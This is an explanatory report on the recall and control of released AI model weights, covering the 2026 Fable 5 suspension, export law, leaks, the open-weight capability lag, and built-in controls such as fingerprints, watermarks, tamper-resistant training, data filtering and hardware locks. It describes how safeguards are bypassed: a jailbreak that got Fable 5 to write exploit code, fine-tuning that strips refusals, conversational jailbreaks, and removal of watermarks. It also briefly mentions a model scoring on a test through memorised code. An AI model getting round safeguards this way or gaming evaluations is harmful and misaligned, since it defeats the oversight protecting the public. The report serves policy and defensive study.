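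Authorities can also order a company to destroy weights. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models that it had developed using customers' photos without proper consent. The order was practical because a single company held the models, and the commission could penalise it for keeping them.

### How Anthropic switched off Fable 5

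Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

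It did so within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Engadget, 2026) puts the number at about 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

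Anthropic complained that the government was "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The word "recalling" is fair because customers never had the weights, so they could no longer run the model once Anthropic ended their access. They kept the answers and code it had already generated for them.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. When Fable 5 came back, every user got the version with the new classifier.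 Microsoft could not have ensured that every user of WizardLM-2 switched to a repaired version.

It is less clear how much danger the withdrawal removed. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot's open-weight series. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and one harmless demonstration doesn't rule out a more serious bypass. But if the result is right, an order to Anthropic could not stop anyone with a copy of Kimi from doing what had alarmed the government.

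The withdrawal also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies which had built Fable 5 into their own software might suffer interruptions even if all their staff were American. They could switch to older Claude models, which stayed online, but might first have to test their software and review their contracts again.

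The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order. One day is far too short to train a model, so the order influenced at most the timing and advertising, though Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) present the release as a response in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue more convincingly that the episode gave foreign customers a reason to distrust services that Washington can cut off overnight. A government that can quickly withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw a harmless one, by mistake or for political reasons.

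### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

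The second ground fits poorly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. More basically, someone who uses a hosted model may not be receiving an export, since they never see the weights or the source code. The department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server was not an export. A bill before Congress would extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its supporters did not think existing law covered it.

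The government could argue that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a foreign company can distil the model through its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unpersuasive. Under the same regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in the form that computers run does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He points out that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology.

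An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to settle the question.

Export law fits model weights better than access to them, because the weights are the technology. But Fable 5's weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, so a rule about weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees. Publishing weights also weakens the law, because export regulations exempt widely available software. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once weights are published and looks for ways export controls could still have an effect.

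### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed case up to December 2025 of anyone stealing a leading AI model's weights from its developer, and none seems to have become public in 2026. The weights of LLaMA and Miqu were leaked rather than stolen.

In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sold access to an image generator specialising in Japanese-style cartoons. NovelAI confirmed that its software had leaked, and the files that circulated as a torrent included the weights of its image models. Hobbyists combined these weights with other versions of Stable Diffusion, and some of the most popular cartoon models of the following years were partly descended from the stolen ones. NovelAI could keep improving its paid service, but it had no way to remove its work from those models.

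In April 2026, news organisations reported that unauthorised people had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. They used the hosted model, as someone with a stolen API key would, and there was no public evidence that they had obtained its weights.

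## Do released weights become less dangerous with time?

The harm that people can do with released weights changes over time, even though the file does not wear out. It falls as software makers fix flaws the model could have exploited and newer models make it redundant, but it rises as users learn to get more out of the model and the hardware needed to run it gets cheaper.

### Why an old model can lose its power to harm

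A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous while many remain, so defenders can make it less useful to attackers by searching with an equally good model and fixing what they find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed roughly 420 over the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Not all of those bugs would have been useful to an attacker, but anyone who tries a weaker model on Firefox now has fewer easy bugs to find.

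Defenders can also keep upgrading their tools, while the released file stays the same. A company that checks its code with the best hosted model of 2026 will probably find most of the flaws that a model downloaded in 2024 could find.

A newer open-weight model can make an older one redundant. Someone planning a cyberattack with Kimi K3.1 Pro gains almost nothing from also having LLaMA, so recalling every copy of LLaMA would now make little difference. This is hardly reassuring, since the older model has become irrelevant only because a more dangerous one is available.

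Some harms don't depend on a flaw that anyone can patch. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still makes fake nude pictures as well as it did in 2022, and accurate instructions for making a poison stay accurate.

### Why the same weights can become more useful

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 review by Tom Davidson and colleagues, compared ways of improving finished models, including better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that runs a model repeatedly on parts of a task, and fine-tuning. The review estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most methods matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These results came from published tests of older models. Developers have since built many of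 the same methods into their models before release, which may leave holders of the weights less to add.

A case from 2026 suggests that further training can still make released weights much more capable. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to its June model GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model for both and attributed the entire improvement to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main collection of text. On an Anthropic test of taking control of a running program, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none of the tasks and GLM-5.3 at 4 out of 100. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code. Few holders of the weights have Z.ai's staff or computers, but the GLM-5.2 licence let any of them train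 the model further.

Holders with less money can run a model for longer. In earlier tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million let models get up to 59% further through simulated attacks and required no special skill from the user. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

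A fixed model also has no information about events after its training, but users can supply it. Anthropic researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, which took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anyone with the model file can do the same with flaws discovered after Z.ai published it.

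Hardware becomes a weaker barrier each year, partly because chips get cheaper and partly because users share what they learn, as Gerganov did with his program for running LLaMA on a laptop. Small models are also improving. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models of any size within a year (*Open-weight models*).

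### How far behind are open-weight models?

How soon a newer model makes old weights redundant depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best hosted models and in open-weight ones. Epoch AI measured this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

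Under Epoch's standard, an open-weight model could count as having caught up with an older model even if it was probably still somewhat worse. Epoch estimated the uncertainty in each score by repeatedly resampling the test results, and the open-weight model had to beat the older one in only 5% of the samples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Even that estimate may be too short. Epoch points out that companies do not always release their best hosted models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that people who run private tests often use open-weight models through outside services, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

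AISI measured only cyber capabilities, in two ways. It gave models 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take a specialist with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

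The resulting range of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI made little effort to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so its estimates may be slightly too long. It also cautions that the July result does not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the large jump that hosted models made in April 2026.

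The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has produced similar and longer estimates. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models overall. In July, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one on cyber tasks. The most recent cyber estimate, from October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

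These estimates, like Raschka's from December, mostly fall between three and eight months, with no agreement on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The gap was longer in the early years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability if hosted models have just improved a lot. The leading US models averaged 76.2% on a joint British and American test of writing exploits for flaws in Chrome, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI reports that Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model on that test, scored 32%. Moonshot reported a score more than twice as high for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same benchmark, though the two tests may not be comparable. None of these estimates measures help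 with biological weapons separately, and the lag there could be quite different.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The spread of exploit-writing during 2026 is an example of such a lag. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Many earlier models could find flaws, but this one could also combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name this ability as one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the model's release in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. The defenders who received the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

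On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at exploiting flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the new model was also strong at building complete exploits by itself. In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to show which is better. Anthropic sells hosted models and benefits if customers distrust open-weight ones. But the security firm Irregular got its strongest result for any open-weight model from GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13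 attack scenarios and refused none.

Part of the model's success may come from memory. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Chrome's code is also public, so memory may have helped both models in Anthropic's tests. But memory cannot explain all of GLM-5.3's success, because it also worked with human researchers to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

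GLM-5.3 had probably caught up with Mythos Preview on some tasks but not others. The October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag put GLM-5.3 level with hosted models from early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview. The estimate uses a cyber index that Epoch AI first built from about fifteen benchmarks, according to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, so a good result on any one benchmark affects it less.

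Defenders got a real head start, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the repair reaches them. The blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that finding and repairing flaws is now fast, and that the hard part is getting the repairs onto people's computers. Firefox's developers, for example, work in public, so attackers can see a repair before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Although Mozilla had been among the first to use Mythos Preview, its users were still exposed between each repair and the next update.

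Such attacks can work without published source code. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argued that permanently stopping the spread would require ever more intrusive controls as the capability became cheaper, and recommended using the buffer to prepare instead.

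*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, describes what such preparation might involve. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. This can mean avoiding harmful use, defending against it or remedying the damage. Against ransomware, for example, police could arrest attackers, hospitals could patch their computers, and hospitals and companies could keep backups to recover without paying.

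The buffer can start earlier and end later than the open-weight lag. It can start before a company releases or even announces a model, if the company warns defenders about what it has seen. It can continue after the weights are published, because not everyone can yet run a model that needs data-centre chips. Its length also varies between defenders. Mozilla could use Mythos Preview from April, but a small hospital had to wait for its software suppliers to send updates.

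Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in 2023 why the buffer would eventually end even if nobody published or stole any weights. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, they point out that chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, while better methods require less computation for the same result. Together these trends make it cheaper to train a model to any given level. Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train and that the price falls by two-thirds every year. After four years it costs

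$100 million × (1/3)^4 ≈ $1.2 million

so far more people can afford it. Pilz and co-authors call this the access effect. At the same time, a company that still spends $100 million gets a much better model than before, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders will therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first and can warn others. They may also have stronger models to defend with when everyone else catches up, although a stronger model does not guarantee a successful defence.

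Publishing the weights lets people skip those four years, since they pay only for inference.

### One file or the whole capability?

Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but its spread may matter less if other developers will soon publish equally capable models. In that case the capability can't be withdrawn either, because even deleting every copy of one model would make it unavailable only for the months until the next model was released.

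The restrictions on Mythos Preview could not stop the ability to write exploits from spreading, but they gave some defenders time to repair software. Tom Uren was premature when he argued in June 2026, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting one leading model no longer made much difference. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest US models.

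The open-weight lag also depends on companies' decisions. A handful of companies publish the best open-weight models, and the lag would grow if they all held back a dangerous one. One company's restraint would achieve little while the others keep publishing. But together their releases make the capability permanent, and the first company to publish determines when it becomes available.

Recalling one model's weights would be much more useful if no substitute were coming soon. A model trained on rare biological data, for example, might have no open-weight equivalent for years because nobody else had the data or a reason to publish such a model. Recovering stolen weights from a leading hosted model would also be worthwhile, since the thief could otherwise use them during the months it took open-weight models to catch up.

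### When do a few months matter?

The value of those months depends on how long the defence takes. While attackers have a capability and the defence against it is not ready, people are exposed:

months of exposure = months until the defence is ready − months until attackers have the capability

There is no exposure if the defence is ready before attackers get the capability. Suppose attackers get a capability five months after it first appears, and a perfect recall would delay them by another four. If repairing the vulnerable software takes eight months, the recall cuts the exposure from three months to none. If the defence against an airborne disease is better ventilation in public buildings, which takes ten years, the recall cuts the exposure from 115 months to 111.

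If the risk is the same every month, the recall prevents slightly more harm in the buildings case. Four fewer months in which someone could start a pandemic would be well worth having, but nearly all of the danger would remain, whereas the software would be safe. The calculation also assumes that defenders use the time, and a delay does not help a hospital that would not have installed the updates anyway.

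Software defenses do not always improve quickly. Browsers update themselves within days, but owners of networked cameras, door locks and heating controls rarely patch them. An industry executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight models to do the most damage to these devices. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly reports that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

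Vaccines take longer still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was unusually fast. A year later, about three billion people had still not had a dose. Scientists cannot tailor a vaccine to a pathogen that nobody has identified, so before an attack governments can only make general preparations, such as building factories, stockpiling masks and setting up systems to detect outbreaks. Most of these take years, so governments have to start before the first model with the dangerous capability appears.

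## Can tags, locks or expiry dates be built into weights?

Developers may be able to slow the spread of a dangerous ability by building controls into the weights before releasing them. They could add marks that identify a copy, train the model so that harmful abilities are hard to restore, or use encryption to stop it from running on unapproved chips or after a certain date. Each control has to keep working even when someone with the file can change any number in it.

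### Fingerprints that identify a leaker

A fingerprint is a slight difference between copies of the same model. Before sending the weights to a partner, the developer raises or lowers each one by a tiny amount, following a secret pattern unique to that partner. The changes are too small to affect the model's answers. If a copy turns up on the internet, the developer subtracts the original weights and checks which partner's pattern best matches the difference.

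Fingerprints can in principle survive a lot of later change because there are so many weights to compare. Suppose that each nudge has size ε, that fine-tuning has since changed the weights by a typical amount σ, and that those changes have nothing to do with the pattern. With N weights, the right partner's pattern stands out from chance by about

ε√N / σ

standard deviations. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights, so √N is about 255,000. Even if fine-tuning changed the weights by 1,000 times as much as the nudges did, the match would be about 255 standard deviations above chance, which leaves no real doubt.

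The calculation is too optimistic about catching people who expect a fingerprint. Two partners can compare their copies to see where they differ, and someone who alters the weights to hide the mark is harder to catch than someone who only fine-tunes them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of mark, including unusual behaviours that developers train into a model so they can recognise it later. According to the surveys it cites, it is still difficult to make a mark both robust and hard to notice.

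A fingerprint that stayed in the weights would lead investigators to the last authorised recipient, as a gun's serial number does. Meta could have used one to find out who leaked LLaMA in 2023, and the risk of exposure might have deterred that person. But the fingerprint would not have brought the file back. Fingerprints are little use against an intruder who steals the developer's master copy, or after an open release, when everyone downloads the same file. A website could give each account its own version, but people can open accounts under false names.

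### Watermarks in a model's output

A watermark lets others recognise a model's output as the work of an AI. A language model usually gives several tokens a reasonable chance of coming next, and the software that runs it picks one. To add a watermark, the software slightly favours tokens from a secret list, which changes with the preceding text. Readers don't notice, but anyone who has the secret can check for the watermark by counting the listed tokens.

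Suppose that each list covers half the vocabulary and that a passage is 200 tokens long. Ordinary text would contain about 100 listed tokens, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

A passage with 140 of them would be more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 10 million passages.

Adding a watermark with software works on a hosted model because the provider runs the software, but someone who holds the weights can run them with software that doesn't add it. Developers can also train the model itself to favour certain tokens as a watermark, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that holders can remove this kind too. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3 and has no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness of open weights.

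A durable watermark would help websites label fake photographs and news reports, but it would do little to stop someone from using a model to get attack code or a poison recipe, since that person doesn't need to publish the answer.

### Tracing modified copies

Related models also resemble each other without a deliberate mark. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its parent than to a model another company trained from scratch. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone, and others who developed statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently.

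Such tests could help a website find renamed or fine-tuned copies of a model it has banned. Hugging Face already struggles to find all the models that break its rules because it hosts so many. But the tests need access to the weights, so they cannot find a copy on a private computer. They would also probably miss a distilled model, whose weights come from a separate training run.

### How common are models without safeguards?

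Unlike a tag, a lock is supposed to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. The usual lock is refusal training, which people routinely remove. Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 "abliterated" models, meaning ones altered to stop refusing, in 2026. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Mindgard sells protection against misuse, but the number of uploads makes his claim believable.

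Removing a model's refusals through fine-tuning is cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A holder can sometimes get a model to ignore its restrictions through conversation alone, without changing the weights. Mindgard spent a week doing this with Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, which then offered help with chemical weapons and assassinations. Hosted models have this weakness too, but their providers can block a method once they learn of it.

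A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may accidentally make it more willing to answer dangerous questions. Even so, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that leading developers thoroughly test what their open-weight models can do once the safeguards are gone. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

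### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusal training leaves the underlying ability in the weights, which is why so little further training brings it back. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make it harder to restore by simulating the attacker during training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program fine-tunes a temporary version of the model as an attacker would, measures how far the safeguard has failed, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this with many attacks, trying to minimise

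a × (average failure of the safeguard after an attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims.

When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to make a simulated attacker's errors as large as possible, the training disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Making the model's guesses as uncertain as possible worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attacker from start to finish. They tested the finished models with up to 26 attacks and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They did not try to stop anyone who could spend a large share of the original training cost, since that person could train an unprotected model instead.

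Later tests found much less protection. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, trying up to 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more willing, specific and convincing answers. It counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74.

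One of the 21 was a version of Llama 3 8B to which TAR's developers had applied the method themselves. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but the protection also reduced its score on the general test before any attack, to about 18%, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of that drop came from not giving answers in the requested format, but most of it came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it slightly reduced the average harmfulness of one model after malicious attacks, from 0.85 to 0.79, and had no effect on two others.

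The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After tuning for this case, a version of TAR cut one model's score from 0.39 to 0.22, and another method, Booster, cut a different model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such training might therefore protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few harmful examples, but it does not stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguard.

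*TamperBench* mostly covers models with up to 8 billion weights, but the two larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested were about as easy to alter. These results are consistent with other evidence. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more, but outside testers have found that the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Casper also helped write *TamperBench*, so the two assessments are not fully independent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes its lowest rating for technological readiness, used for ideas that lack a working prototype.

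### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the training data unfiltered for one model, and for the others they removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

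A program first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Around 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. The strictest filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small AI system checked the flagged documents meant for the final part of training and kept those that seemed harmless. Checking them took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

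O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology, as a proxy for knowledge of more dangerous topics. The original test was poor because always choosing the longest answer got 46% right. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tried a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, although removing so many documents may have had effects that standard tests miss.

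O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could teach the missing biology back by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text.

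This is the best evidence so far that a lock can last, but 10,000 steps is not much for a serious attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $100 to $140 at $3 to $4 per chip-hour. Someone who can run a few hundred steps can usually run many more. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The test they used and its accompanying datasets, which cover biology, chemistry and computer security, cost more than $200,000 to make, and experts would have to supply the details of a real weapon. Nobody has measured how much such data an attacker would need.

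Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues asked the models 1,000 questions, with and without a short scientific text containing the answer. The filtered models answered well when they had the text. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the text, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

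A user who already has the right document may not gain much from the model. But AI systems can now search the web, and a model that knows a field may, like a human expert, be better at finding and combining documents. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If knowing the field helps a lot with searching, filtering would still have some value when the model is online.

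Filtering seems to work best for specialised facts. It has been much less successful against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive. Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than biology, because finding flaws to repair takes much the same knowledge as finding flaws to exploit. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on the company's own security test only modestly. Outsiders also cannot easily check what a developer removed. Casper and colleagues discuss methods of proving how a developer trained a model, which might eventually let outsiders verify what was filtered.

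### Modules that a developer can remove

A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge even when the user is a vaccine researcher. A developer could train a second model on the full data for trusted customers, but would pay for much of the training twice. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried to get both versions from one training run. Most of them work at the research company AE Studio, and two at Anthropic.

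The GRAM method adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. During training, text about virology always changes the virology modules but only sometimes changes the shared part of the model, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the modules. The developer can then remove the modules from the weights it publishes and keep them on its own servers for approved users.

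Roland and colleagues measured what was left with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model does. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training.

In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, models with 800 million weights kept the wanted knowledge and lost the rest about as well as separately filtered ones. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM had this advantage because text about a subject tended to change the module that already specialised in it. This would matter in practice because no developer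 can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

Much of what a small model learns from virology text is ordinary English, which helps explain why the ratio is still 0.60 after virology is removed. As Roland and colleagues increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind. That is encouraging, though they trained only one model of each kind at the largest sizes, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 560 times as large as their biggest.

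Roland and colleagues also tested resistance to tampering much less severely than O'Brien and colleagues did, using about 500,000 tokens of fine-tuning text on each subject instead of 305 million. They expect that a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. In July 2026, Anthropic called this kind of research promising but argued that tests before release should determine whether it makes an open-weight model safe enough.

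A developer that published the rest of the model would also have to keep the deleted modules secret indefinitely. Roland and colleagues found that switching a module back on restores the model's ordinary performance on that subject. In the model with 800 million weights, the modules for one subject contain about 49 million, which take up roughly 100 megabytes at 16 bits each. If someone leaked them, anyone with the published file could add them back.

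### Encryption, approved chips and expiry

Weights do not expire on their own, but a developer could build in an expiry date. It would encrypt the file and store the key inside approved chips, designed to decrypt the weights internally and never reveal them. The chip would check for a valid permit before running the model. If permits lasted 30 days, the developer could end a customer's use by not renewing the permit, without having to collect the file.

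The chip itself has to enforce an expiry date, and it needs a trustworthy way to tell the time. An expiry date in ordinary software would be much weaker, because the holder could delete the check or change the computer's clock. Even a chip-enforced lock fails permanently if someone extracts the unencrypted weights, since that copy runs anywhere and never expires.

Hardware locks are therefore safer when few people have them. Suppose that each approved machine has a 0.1% chance per year of giving up the weights. With ten machines, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 1%. With 1,000 machines it is

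1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

if the chances are independent. In practice, one flaw in a chip's design could expose them all.

Open release makes locks harder to enforce because anyone is meant to be able to run the weights on their own hardware. Giving every computer the decryption key would also give it to every potential attacker, as with DVDs. Restricting the model to approved chips would let the developer cut users off, which many users chose open weights to avoid.

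A hardware lock makes more sense for a hospital or government agency that wants to run a powerful model on its own premises and accepts the restriction. It would also reduce the damage from a leak, because a stolen copy would be useless without an approved chip. Barnett and colleagues recommend it for that reason, but give it the same lowest readiness rating. Casper and colleagues expect the need for specialised hardware to limit such locks to a few niche uses.

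The developer could instead keep part of the model on its own server and give customers the rest. That slows the model down, because data has to travel back and forth for each token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Another proposal uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers without decrypting them. Customers could hold the encrypted model but would need the developer to encrypt each request. Existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has tens of thousands of times more.

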